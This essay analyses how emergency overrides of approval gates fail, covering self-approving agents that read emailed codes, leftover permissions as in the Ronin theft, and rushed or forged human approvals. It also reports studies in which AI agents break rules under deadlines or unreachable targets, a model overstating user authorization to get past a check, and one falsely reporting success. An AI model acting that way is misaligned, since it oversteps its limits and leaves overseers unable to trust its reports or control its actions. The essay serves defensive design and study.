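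Agents can also misstate their authority. In some of the cases that Anthropic's monitoring caught, Mythos 5.1 got around a check by overstating what the user had authorized. An agent could get around any override that accepts its own report that "the user approved this as urgent" in the same way. An AI approver might not catch the overstatement, since Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. That finding comes from a general audit of the model's behavior, not a trial of emergency gates, but claims of an emergency are often unverifiable too, particularly when the monitoring is down. Outsiders can exploit the same weakness in people by talking hurried staff into declaring a false emergency.

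Self-declaration also makes the override faster than the gate even when there is no emergency, because the requester only has to type a sentence instead of waiting for an approver. Anyone with a deadline has a reason to choose the override, and each use that goes unquestioned makes the next one easier. Cloudflare's engineers mostly resisted this, but their AI reviewers were lenient. People have a stronger reason to go around a gate that makes them wait for every change to production.

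### The agent can read the second approval

Many services email a one-time code that must be entered before a sensitive change. Entering the code proves access to the inbox. Designers take this as proof that the account's owner agreed, which was reasonable when only the owner read the inbox. Some people now give an agent access to their email so it can answer messages or respond to alerts.

Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, offers wallets that AI agents can use to make payments. The user logs in with an email address and a one-time code, and can then set a spending policy, which acts as a permission gate for money. The policy might limit transfers to 100 USDC each and 500 a day, or allow payments only to listed addresses. To protect this gate, Circle asks for a second code whenever someone sets a policy, which it sends to the same email address.

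An agent that can read this inbox can therefore obtain both codes. Circle warns users that anyone who can read the inbox can log in and carry out any wallet operation, "including changing your spending policies". It advises them never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email and to enter the code themselves.

The spending limit therefore depends on the user following that advice. Circle receives the same code whether a person or an agent read it, and records a confirmed policy change either way. Codes work only once and login requests expire after ten minutes, which helps against someone who finds an old code but not against a reader who sees each new code arrive. Circle also supports a login procedure for scripts and for agents that can't answer on-screen prompts. A person can still read the code and pass it on, but the procedure doesn't require a person to be there.

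A session lasts 28 days after login, far longer than most tasks, so it is closer to a standing credential than a short-lived one. Spending policies also don't work on the test network, so users can't try a limit, or the approval that guards it, before real money is at stake.

Circle describes this as a risk and does not report that any agent has raised its own limit. The risk would be greater at a company that used emailed codes as a backup for its approval service. The code for the emergency restart at 2 a.m. would go to the on-call inbox, which the operations agent may well be monitoring for alerts. The agent could then request the restart and approve it with the code, and the log would record an approval from the on-call engineer. A code posted in a shared chat channel has the same weakness. If the approver has to reply in the channel instead, the agent could approve its own request only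 if it could post under the approver's name.

### Nobody withdraws the temporary permission

People grant temporary permissions when something is going wrong and someone is asking for help. Withdrawing them is less urgent, because an unused permission causes no trouble that anyone notices. Someone still has to revoke the permission after people stop using it, although the designer assumes it will end when the need does.

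The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 shows what can happen in between. Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game *Axie Infinity*. The bridge held assets that users had moved from Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, and released them when users withdrew. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. This is multi-signature approval, which requires at least k of n key-holders to approve an action, here with k = 5 and n = 9. Sky Mavis controlled four validators, and a separate organization, Axie DAO, ran another.

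In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions to users because of "an immense user load", according to *Back to Building*, the Ronin operator's post-mortem. Axie DAO added Sky Mavis to a list of parties allowed to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the list.

About three months later, attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to take control of the company's four validators. This gave them four of the five signatures they needed. They got the fifth, Axie DAO's, through the server Sky Mavis used for free transactions, which could still obtain it. On March 23 they forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a theft The Record reported in *More than $625 million stolen in DeFi hack of Ronin Network*. The FBI later attributed the theft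 to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group.

The bridge's signature rule worked as written. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) confirms that the signatures on the forged withdrawals matched the five validators. The rule counted signatures but could not detect that one company's systems had produced all five. While the leftover permission lasted, the bridge was only as secure as Sky Mavis. Sky Mavis also had no proper system for tracking large outflows, so it discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

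Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause. It raised the threshold from five signatures to eight and began adding validators. Requiring eight signatures would have stopped this attack, since the attackers had only five, but so would deleting one entry from the list in December, which would have left them with four. Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators failed to keep up with the chain, and a higher threshold might have delayed honest withdrawals. Ronin also said that the evidence pointed to social engineering "rather than a technical flaw". That explains how the attackers gained access, but they still needed the old permission to withdraw the money.

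No AI agent was involved, and Axie DAO granted the permission to cope with heavy traffic, not to get past a broken gate. But the same sequence could easily follow a payments outage. With the approval service down, the engineer might add a rule that lets the operations agent restart services without approval until morning. The approval service recovers, but nobody removes the rule. Weeks later the agent can still restart any service in production, and because the ordinary rules now allow it, the restarts trigger no alert or review.

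## What urgency does to the people who hold and approve the key

An engineer who loosens the gate's rules during an outage wants customers to be able to pay and has little time to think about the consequences. An attacker can exploit that time pressure or create it.

Suppose a company requires the security lead's approval before anyone uses the emergency key. At 2 a.m. the lead gets a message from the on-call engineer saying that the checkout is down, the approval service isn't responding, and they need the key for a restart. Before agreeing, the lead should confirm that there is an outage, that the engineer really sent the message, and that a restart makes sense. Given an hour, the lead would check the monitoring, call the engineer and read the logs. But while payments are failing, the lead will probably confirm only the outage, which is quickest to check, and trust the rest because the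 name is familiar and earlier messages like this were genuine.

A thief who had taken over the engineer's chat account could send the same message. The thief could even be citing a real outage, since any customer who tries to pay can see that the checkout is down. Confirming the outage would therefore not show the lead that the engineer sent the message.

The lead also faces pressure to approve. Delay immediately leads to failed payments and messages from colleagues, while the harm from a wrong approval may stay hidden for days, as it did after the Ronin theft. Everyone will know by morning if the lead refuses a genuine request, but the lead may never find out that a refused request was false.

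### Experiments with time pressure

*The impact of time pressure on cybersecurity behaviour* (Chowdhury, Adam and Skinner, 2019) reviews the research. It describes how mental load and stress can make users behave less securely when they are juggling several tasks against deadlines. *Time pressure in human cybersecurity behavior* (Chowdhury, Adam and Teubner, 2020) sets out a theoretical framework and possible countermeasures.

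In many of the relevant experiments, people try to tell fraudulent messages from genuine ones, which is close to the security lead's task. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, a 2025 experiment, compared a group under time pressure with a control group. The test statistics imply about 170 participants. Performance was scored with d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart, where zero means guessing. The hurried group averaged 1.70 and the control group 2.49. Time pressure accounted for about 4.5% of the variation between people, so other differences mattered much more.

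Those averages appear to be sums of the scores for two types of fraud, so the typical score would be about 0.85 with time pressure and 1.25 without. Someone with no leaning toward either answer would then judge roughly 66% of cases correctly with time pressure and 73% without. The drop is modest for one decision, but an attacker can try many approvers and needs only one to say yes.

Participants were also worse at spotting frauds that offered a way to avoid a loss (0.88) than frauds that offered a gain (1.22). A request to end an outage is about avoiding a loss, so a fraudulent one may be harder to spot.

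An earlier experiment, *Email fraud*, also found that people made fewer correct decisions under time pressure, though it described the effect as relatively small. It suggests that hurried people rely more on intuition and notice less of the information in the email.

Other studies have mixed findings on whether an urgent message has the same effect as a real time limit. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a review, reports that people reading phishing emails tend to focus on the urgent parts and overlook the source, grammar and spelling. But it also cites research in which a demand for a quick decision did not change how people processed the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a study in which people who paid attention to an email's source and grammar were less susceptible to phishing, while those who paid attention to its subject line and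 urgency cues were more susceptible.

Urgency can also make people suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected participants' comments on personalized phishing emails written by language models. Of the comments that cited urgency or pressure as a point for or against an email, 52.4% counted it in the email's favor and 47.6% counted it against. One participant found that a 48-hour deadline made the email more believable, while another asked, "Why must this be urgent?" These percentages don't measure how many people were deceived, but they suggest that some readers treat urgency as a warning. Urgency probably wouldn't make the security lead suspicious at 2 a.m., because a real outage would also produce an urgent message.

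Most of these results come from people judging messages in a study rather than at work. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* notes that half the emails in its test were phishing, and that participants knew the aim of the research, which tends to make people suspicious. The security lead, who sees mostly genuine requests and isn't expecting a test, may miss more false requests than participants did, although an engineer's knowledge of the system could help. Hurry probably worsens judgment about emergency keys too, but the size of the effect may differ.

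### Forged emergencies

Technology companies already have something like an emergency override for customers' data. An emergency data request lets an authority ask a company for information immediately, without the additional reviews that would check whether the request is legitimate. Schneier on Security's *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* counts these requests among "non-technical backdoors" because both criminals and the police can use them.

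The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were probably taking over government email accounts, in the United States and abroad, to send companies forged emergency data requests. Some requests claimed that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered at once. The FBI says criminals understand why these requests are urgent and use that urgency to cut short the company's analysis.

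In 2025, Charter Communications, a US internet provider, received a forged emergency email in the name of a Florida police officer. TechSpot, summarizing a report by *Wired*, says the company handed over a customer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address within minutes. The British financial company Revolut confirmed a similar mistake in September 2026. *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (Martin, 2026) reports that the fraudsters wrote from a real government agency's email domain. Customers shared notices saying the exposed data included passport copies and bank statements. Revolut said only a limited number of customers were affected.

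Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the Revolut fraud, because the address was genuine, and it would not expose a message sent from the engineer's stolen chat account either. But PayPal refused a forged request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, even though it included a case number and a legal code. These cases don't show how often forged requests succeed, because companies have little reason to announce the ones they refuse and can't report the ones they never notice.

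Help desks face a similar problem with staff who say they can't log in. *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and partner agencies abroad, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. Its members pose as employees and persuade support staff to reset passwords or move the second login check to a device the group controls. They gather personal details beforehand, so a caller who knows an employee's details may still be an impostor.

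A help desk that can reset a key-holder's login can, in effect, give away the emergency key. Locking the key in a secure store behind a second login check protects little if a stranger can phone the help desk and have both the password and the check reassigned. The advisory also warns that members of the group frequently join incident response calls, so the security lead can't assume that everyone on the outage call belongs there.

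### Rushed patches in November 2026

Urgency can also lead honest staff to make damaging changes. In November 2026, several large US systems failed within six days. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, cites the journalist Nicole Perlroth's list: a Microsoft outage on November 12; a nationwide halt to flights on November 13; disruption at major banks, including Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase, on November 16; and the failure of a classified network at the National Security Agency on November 17.

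Many people blamed the recent tech outages on patches, the updates that fix security flaws. AI models now find flaws much faster than before, and companies hurry to fix them before attackers with similar tools can use them. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, says Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the previous November.

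Officials gave only a partial explanation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was sometimes causing "short-term disruption". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were related. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98% certain that the cause was not a cyberattack and blamed new technology on top of very old computer systems.

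The most specific statement came from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, who linked botched patches to the NSA failure and the bank outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*, *Fortune*). The claim that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing has weaker support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, traces it to three unnamed people who described private talks to *The Washington Sun*. Most of the companies and agencies involved blamed system upgrades that went wrong.

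Two commentators suggested how hurry might have caused the failures. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told *Fortune* that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Both explanations are plausible, but neither speaker cited approval records from a bank or the NSA, and Reuters still described the causes of the disruptions as unclear.

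Nobody has reported that an emergency key was involved. But if the commentators are right, staff had to choose, like the engineer at 2 a.m., between a known danger and a repair they had no time to test. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defends the disruption by comparing it to closing a cracked bridge, which is inconvenient but better than letting the bridge collapse. A rushed patch can therefore be the right decision even if it causes an outage.

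But few flaws turn out to be such emergencies. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The true share may be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed and others may come later. Even so, a company that rushes every patch will skip tests on many patches that could have waited.

### What approval rates can show

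The best figures on how people approve AI agents' requests come from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

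Reviewers who approve 97% of override requests may be approving them without scrutiny, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A cautious reviewer who refused the dangerous request and two safe ones would approve 97%, as would a reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random. The cautious reviewer would catch every dangerous request, while the random one would catch only 3% of them on average. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

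Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each one, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

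The drop over a session seems more likely to come from habit or fatigue than from time pressure. A company that uses its emergency key once a year should have less of this problem than one that uses it weekly. But a security lead who has spent the evening approving an agent's ordinary requests may bring the same habit to a 2 a.m. emergency request.

People seem to look harder at some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They probably reject plans more often partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with, even when it is safe. It may still help to show the security lead the whole repair once, including what it will change, instead of asking for approval of each command. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

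### Whether training solves the problem

One objection is that on-call engineers, unlike ordinary email users, handle outages for a living. Some are very good at it, as Google's engineers showed in June 2025.

However, diagnosing a fault quickly is a different skill from recognizing a false request. An engineer who restarts the checkout soon sees whether it worked and can learn from that. An approver who lets in an impostor may get no such feedback, and may even count the night as a success if the checkout recovers. Years of outages could therefore make someone faster at approving requests without making them better at recognizing false ones.

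Security knowledge may also help less when people are in a hurry. *Working conditions and cybersecurity* (Gerdenitsch and Wurhofer, 2023) surveyed 214 employees of four public organizations. Employees who knew more about security complied more with security rules, but this link was weaker among those under more time pressure. The link between knowledge and voluntary efforts to improve security was stronger among employees with more freedom to make decisions. This gives some support to letting the security lead delay a request without asking a manager. But the survey recorded employees' own perceptions at one point in time, so it can't establish that time pressure caused the difference.

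A rehearsal like Cloudflare's can show whether staff know where the key is, whether it works and how long the process takes. An announced exercise gives less practice at refusing people, because everyone knows the requests are genuine. A company could include an unannounced false request, similar to the simulated phishing emails that many companies send their staff. There is little evidence that such practice improves an approver's judgment in a real outage.

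A fixed call-back procedure relies less on judgment. The security lead ends the conversation and calls the engineer on a number the company stored beforehand. The FBI similarly recommends that a company suspicious of an emergency data request contact both the sender and the originating authority. But the Revolut fraudsters used a genuine government address, so a reply to the sender might have reached them. A rule that applies only when someone is suspicious will also miss the most convincing forgeries. The company should therefore call every time, using a number that doesn't come from the request.

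Fraudsters seem to treat outside contact as a threat. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counted nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026. It describes callers who keep victims on the phone for the whole fraud, which makes it harder to call anyone else, and urge them not to tell family, banks or the police. These tactics are a good reason to expect call-backs to help, but they don't show how many frauds call-backs stop.

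A check can add only a short delay. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), participants had to complete a small task before an email link would open. The slowest version, which involved typing, took a median of 10 seconds, versus 3 seconds for a passive warning. A phone call takes longer, but the engineer is already awake, and a two-minute call would add little to an outage that has lasted half an hour.

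Call-backs can fail too. The phone system may be part of the outage, and according to the FBI and CISA advisory, Scattered Spider has persuaded phone companies to transfer employees' numbers to the group. So before an emergency, the company needs to arrange a second way to reach each key-holder. Even a successful call confirms only who is asking, so the security lead would still have to check the logs to judge the diagnosis.

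## What urgency does to an AI agent's rule-following

The engineer at 2 a.m. may also put pressure on the AI agent. Suppose the agent's instructions forbid it to restart anything in production without approval, and the engineer writes that customers can't pay and the checkout has to be back in five minutes. If someone has left the emergency key in the incident notes, the instruction to get approval may be all that stops the agent.

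The closest experiments test whether a model keeps to a rule in its instructions when a user says time is short. They use simulated office work, such as buying supplies or booking travel, and none gives the agent an emergency key. One also tests a rule that depends on a confirmation from the system, though without a deadline.

### Buying toner in a hurry

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a fictional company. Each model's instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. An employee asked which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. Three suppliers charged about $3,000 and delivered in two or three days, but lacked ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 or more and took seven or eight days.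 A model was counted as compliant if it recommended a certified supplier.

The wording of the rule greatly affected compliance even before the employee applied any pressure. A strict version required certified suppliers, and ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. A weaker version only reported that the state had passed a regulation, and average compliance was 70%. When the weaker version added that the company might have to pay a small fine but would probably not get caught, the average fell to 45%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a known effect in which people may treat a fine as a price for breaking the rule. Instructions that tell an agent how rarely anyone reviews overrides might reduce compliance in a similar way.

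The employee then tried nine kinds of pressure against the weak version. The table gives the average compliance across the models, calculated from the published rates. For the last column, the models' instructions also required them to follow the law whatever the user asked.

| Pressure from the employee | No fine | Small fine | Small fine, told to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery deadline | 11% | 1% | 25% |
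| Claiming the authority to make an exception | 6% | 19% | 71% |
| Ordering the model to ignore the rule | 43% | 23% | 78% |
| A tight budget | 51% | 25% | 56% |
| Saying that audits are rare | 53% | 27% | 72% |
| A manager's order that cites the budget | 39% | 28% | 77% |
| Saying that another office got away with it | 55% | 30% | 65% |
| Saying that a manager has agreed | 41% | 37% | 85% |
| Saying that most companies ignore the rule | 59% | 39% | 72% |

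The deadline lowered compliance the most overall. Under the deadline in the small-fine condition, GPT-OSS-120B complied 9% of the time, Mistral Small complied 8% of the time, and the other ten models never complied. With no fine, however, an employee who claimed the authority to make an exception lowered compliance slightly more than the deadline did.

The extra instruction raised average compliance from 19% to 71% when the employee claimed authority, but only from 1% to 25% when there was a deadline. Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely, while three models still never complied. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that models treat a claim of authority as a challenge to the rule but treat a deadline as an ordinary fact about the task. If that is right, a stern instruction would protect the operations agent better against a pushy user than against the pressure of a real outage.

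Across all the experiments, 96% of the models' answers that broke the rule also mentioned it, usually to explain why the savings or the circumstances outweighed it. An engineer who reads the agent's reasons would therefore have a good chance of noticing the violation.

Asking the agent to think again is a weaker check. Okamoto and colleagues followed up on models that had broken the rule under a deadline despite the extra instruction. In the small-fine condition, a neutral request to double-check corrected between 0% and 27% of the answers, depending on the model. Telling the model that the regulation required a certified supplier corrected 58% to 100%. The models could apply the rule once the user stated it, although they may also have been giving in to the user a second time. Either way, this check requires the engineer to know the rule, and the engineer is also the person asking for the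 restart at 2 a.m.

### Whether the deadline was the cause

The employee set a deadline and told the model that the certified suppliers would take too long, so the model could not both obey the rule and meet the deadline. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to that conflict. To measure the effect of time pressure alone, the list would need a certified supplier that delivers in two days, so that delivery time could not explain the choice of an uncertified one.

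In the payments outage, an agent in a hurry can still ask for approval if the approval service works. If the service is down, obeying the rule means leaving customers unable to pay, which is closer to what the toner experiment tested.

A sensible assistant that can't satisfy both demands would say so and ask the employee what to do. The study has no good way to credit that answer because it excludes every reply that doesn't name a supplier. These excluded replies made up 0.2% to 12.7% of the total, depending on the model, but as many as ten of the 25 replies in a single condition. Counting them as correct would probably raise some of the rates without reversing the main result.

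The finding that every model fell to 9% or less is also less dramatic than it sounds, because five of the twelve complied at most 20% of the time in the same condition without any pressure, so their rates could not fall far. The real evidence comes from the other seven. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 96% to 9%, Qwen 3.5 Flash from 84% to 0% and Mistral Small from 80% to 8%, while the remaining four started between 40% and 68% and fell to 0%. The exact figures are uncertain with about 25 trials in each condition, but chance is very unlikely to explain drops that large in all seven models.

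The effect of a deadline on a strict rule is less clear, because the detailed deadline results cover only the weak version of the purchasing rule, which stopped short of requiring a certified supplier. A rule that forbids changes to production without approval leaves less room for interpretation. Most of the models obeyed the strict purchasing rule perfectly without pressure, but that doesn't show how they would respond to a deadline.

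The choice of models also limits the result. Ten were open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself, and two were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. These are cheaper or older than the strongest models available, and a stronger model might do better, but Okamoto and colleagues chose them because companies often prefer them for cost and control. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a company can't assume that a model with a higher score will follow its rules and would have to test the one it plans to use.

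### When no permitted plan works

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) took three existing tests of AI agents, added a medical scenario, and imposed strict rules that deliberately conflicted with the user's goal. In one travel task, the rules forbid flying, but only a flight can get the user there on time. When a task had no acceptable solution, an agent could succeed by refusing and explaining why the task was impossible, which the toner experiment did not allow.

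The agents' scores measure safety adherence, the share of applicable rules an agent kept at each step, averaged over all steps. A score of 0.7 means the agent kept an average of 70% of the applicable rules per step, not that 70% of its tasks were free of violations. The last column of the table shows the scores when the part of the agent that made the plan did not see the signs of pressure.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure, hidden from the planner |
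|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.354 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | — |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | — |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that agents trade safety for success, and GPT-4o fits this description because its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690 while its adherence fell. Llama-3-70B's success rate also rose slightly. But the other three models' success rates fell along with their adherence, so breaking the rules did not reliably get the task done.

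They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models construct better excuses. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell the most under pressure, but they started much higher. Even under high pressure, both models kept more of the rules than the other three did under low pressure. The measure of excuse-making also has a weakness, since GPT-4o graded every model's reasoning, including its own.

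One worked example comes closer than the toner experiment to separating the effect of urgency from that of an impossible task. An agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, tried some alternatives, and then decided to book a flight "as an exception". When Jiang and Tang removed the signs of urgency, the agent reached the same dead end but refused and explained that no permitted route was available. The task was impossible both times, which suggests that urgency has an effect of its own. But this is a single example, so it doesn't show how often urgency makes the difference.

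The gradual change in the Tokyo example is relevant to outages. The agent considered breaking the rule only after several permitted attempts had failed. In a preliminary study, Jiang and Tang found that longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents less likely to follow rules, even when the user expressed no urgency. During a night of failing services, the operations agent would face both conditions before the engineer mentioned time.

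Hiding the pressure from the planner recovered about 40% of the lost adherence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20% for Qwen3-32B and only 10% for GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang take this as confirmation that agents break rules because they perceive pressure. But most of GPT-4o's loss must have another cause, most likely the conflict itself, which remains when the planner can't see the signs of urgency.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions helped Qwen3-32B more than hiding the pressure did (0.409), but GPT-4o did slightly worse with it than with no remedy (0.511). Asking the agents to criticize their own plans made little difference for either model.

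An operations agent needs some of this information, because it can't repair services without knowing which ones are failing. A company could still divide the work between two components. One would diagnose the outage, and the other would decide whether the proposed repair needs approval. The second would receive only the command, its target and the rules, because its decision doesn't depend on whether it is 2 a.m. or the engineer is desperate.

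### Targets and authority without a deadline

If a conflict between goal and rule makes agents misbehave, they should misbehave even without a deadline. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models in simulated economic jobs such as managing a portfolio, setting wages and pricing goods. Each decision came in three versions: the agent had only a performance target, the user asked it to break a rule, or someone else, such as a manager or client, pressed it to break one.

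Agents sometimes broke rules most often when they had only a target to meet. In one portfolio task, the rules capped the size of the agent's position. All eight models refused every time the user asked them to exceed the cap. But when they had only a target for returns, two models exceeded it in more than 90% of their actions, and two others did so in more than 30%. Testing the models only by asking them to break the rule would have made all eight look safe.

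Ling and colleagues then ran some of the tasks for 30 rounds, raising the target every ten rounds. In a matched control, the target stayed the same. All eight models followed the portfolio rule for the first ten rounds. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, they broke the rule in 88% of their actions on average, while no model broke it in the control. The violations rose suddenly, so anyone watching for an upward trend would have noticed it too late for most of the models.

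An agent that follows one rule won't necessarily follow another. In a wage-setting task whose final target was below the legal minimum wage, five models paid less than the minimum, but GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. However, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the portfolio rule in at least 90% of their actions once the portfolio target was unreachable.

These results support reading the toner experiment as mainly a test of impossible demands. They also suggest that the operations agent can go wrong even without a panicking engineer. A standing target to restore the checkout within five minutes becomes unreachable when the approval service is down, and the agent may then treat the approval rule as an obstacle to the target.

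Pressure can also come from people with power in the company. Okamoto and colleagues added a note to the model's instructions in which the purchasing director let it use any supplier. With no fine, average compliance fell from 70% to 17%. A board policy that put cost first lowered the average to 5%. Both are arguably instructions rather than pressure, and the board's policy told the model to treat fines as a business cost. Still, a company that writes "uptime comes first" into its operations agent's instructions may weaken the approval rule a few lines below.

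Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied authority in simulated multi-agent companies. In one scenario, an agent reviews an incident while a colleague wrongly insists that an outside vendor caused it. The agent's public report blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern. When the colleague was a vice president with power over the reviewer, that rose to 20%, and the agent opened fewer of the evidence records. A follow-up with 48 runs tried to separate rank from power. Power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while a senior title alone did not, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An agent asked to confirm a diagnosis at 2 a.m. might likewise check it less carefully if it came from someone who could overrule the agent.

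Another scenario from Ma and colleagues varied time pressure directly. A group of agents had to send a contract to the reviewer who had the relevant company policies. Under standard conditions, they chose the wrong reviewer in 23 of 30 runs. Of the changes tested, removing the time pressure most improved the agents' combined performance at choosing the reviewer and finding the contract's main flaw. This scenario measures decision quality rather than obedience to a rule, but an agent that picks the wrong approver in a hurry could undermine a gate without breaking any rule.

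### When the system confirms the permission

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rule that mostly held under pressure, in contrast to the results so far. Seven models acted as customer-support agents that could change the email address on an account. The policy allowed the change only if the system reported that the user had passed a verification check. The simulated users claimed expertise, said that others agreed with them, cited sources or kept repeating the demand.

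Each model had 960 conversations with users who had not passed the check, including some controls without pressure. Five models never made the change in these conversations: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 14B, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro. They still carried out at least 98% of the requests from users who had passed.

Basta and colleagues generated the 960 conversations from 30 versions of one scenario, so the conversations were not independent. If they had been, finding no violations would have made a true violation rate above about 0.3% unlikely. The result is strong evidence about this kind of account change but weaker evidence about other tasks.

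The two smaller models did worse. Ministral 3B changed the address without verification in 58 of the 672 conversations that counted, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B did so in only 12 of 960, but it refused half of the users who had passed the check. It also told some users that it had changed the address when it hadn't. In an outage, a false report of success could be as harmful as an unauthorized restart, because the engineer might stop looking for the fault.

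A model's general tendency to give in didn't predict whether it would follow the account rule. In a separate study, Basta and colleagues had users dispute the models' correct answers to exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B gave up its correct answer in at least 96% of those conversations, yet it never changed an account without verification. A model that is easily argued out of a correct answer may still follow a firm limit on its actions.

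This study didn't put the models under a deadline, so its results don't contradict the toner experiment. But the missing deadline can't explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek V3.2 gave opposite results in the two studies under a similar kind of pressure. In the toner experiment's small-fine condition, it never followed the rule when the employee claimed the authority to make an exception, but as a support agent, it never broke the rule for a user who claimed authority.

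Several differences may explain this. The employee claimed authority to waive the rule, while the support agent's users mostly claimed expertise that had no bearing on who owned the account. The purchasing rule was also weak, and DeepSeek followed it only 20% of the time before anyone applied pressure. The account policy was strict and explicitly barred the agent from overruling the system's verdict. It also let the agent help by sending a new code or passing the request to a human, while the purchasing assistant had no such alternative when the deadline ruled out both certified suppliers.

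The remaining difference, which may be important, is the system's report that the user failed verification. A written rule leaves the agent to judge whether the present case is an exception, and an emergency is a persuasive reason to think it is. The report leaves much less to judge, because the agent only has to read it and nothing the user says can change it. This suggests the hypothesis that a rule tied to a signal the agent can check will hold up better under urgency than a rule that exists only in its instructions.

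A signal may not be enough if the agent has to ask for it. In another scenario from Ma and colleagues, one agent passed an employee's request to a specialist agent with access to restricted information. The specialist could check what the employee was allowed to see, but it did not do so in any of the 90 runs, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of them. Ma and colleagues then redesigned the system so that each request included the employee's confirmed permissions. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information got out and the agents still answered the request. The redesign also changed the software around the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model reading the permissions. With only 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Even so, the contrast suggests that the agent should automatically receive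 an approval status with each task.

The signal may be weakest in the situation that calls for an override. Ministral 3B changed the address in 15 of 480 conversations when the system reported a failed code, but in 62 of 480 when it reported that nobody had attempted verification. All 12 of Ministral 8B's violations also occurred when nobody had attempted verification. The other five models never broke the rule in either case, so this may be a problem only for small models. But when the approval service is down, the operations agent likewise gets no decision rather than a refusal, so it could assume that the request would have been approved.

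### An experiment that would separate the causes

Nobody can settle the hypothesis by comparing these studies, because they differ in too many ways at once. A direct test would put the same models in the same outage and vary three things independently:

1. whether the engineer sets a deadline
2. whether any permitted action would fix the problem in time
3. whether the system reports the approval status of each action, or the agent has only a written rule that requires approval

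This gives eight conditions. The rule should be equally strict in all of them, and the agent should always be able to refuse or call another person. The researchers should count those responses as correct and judge the agent by the commands it runs, because an agent's own account may be wrong, as Ministral 8B's false reports show.

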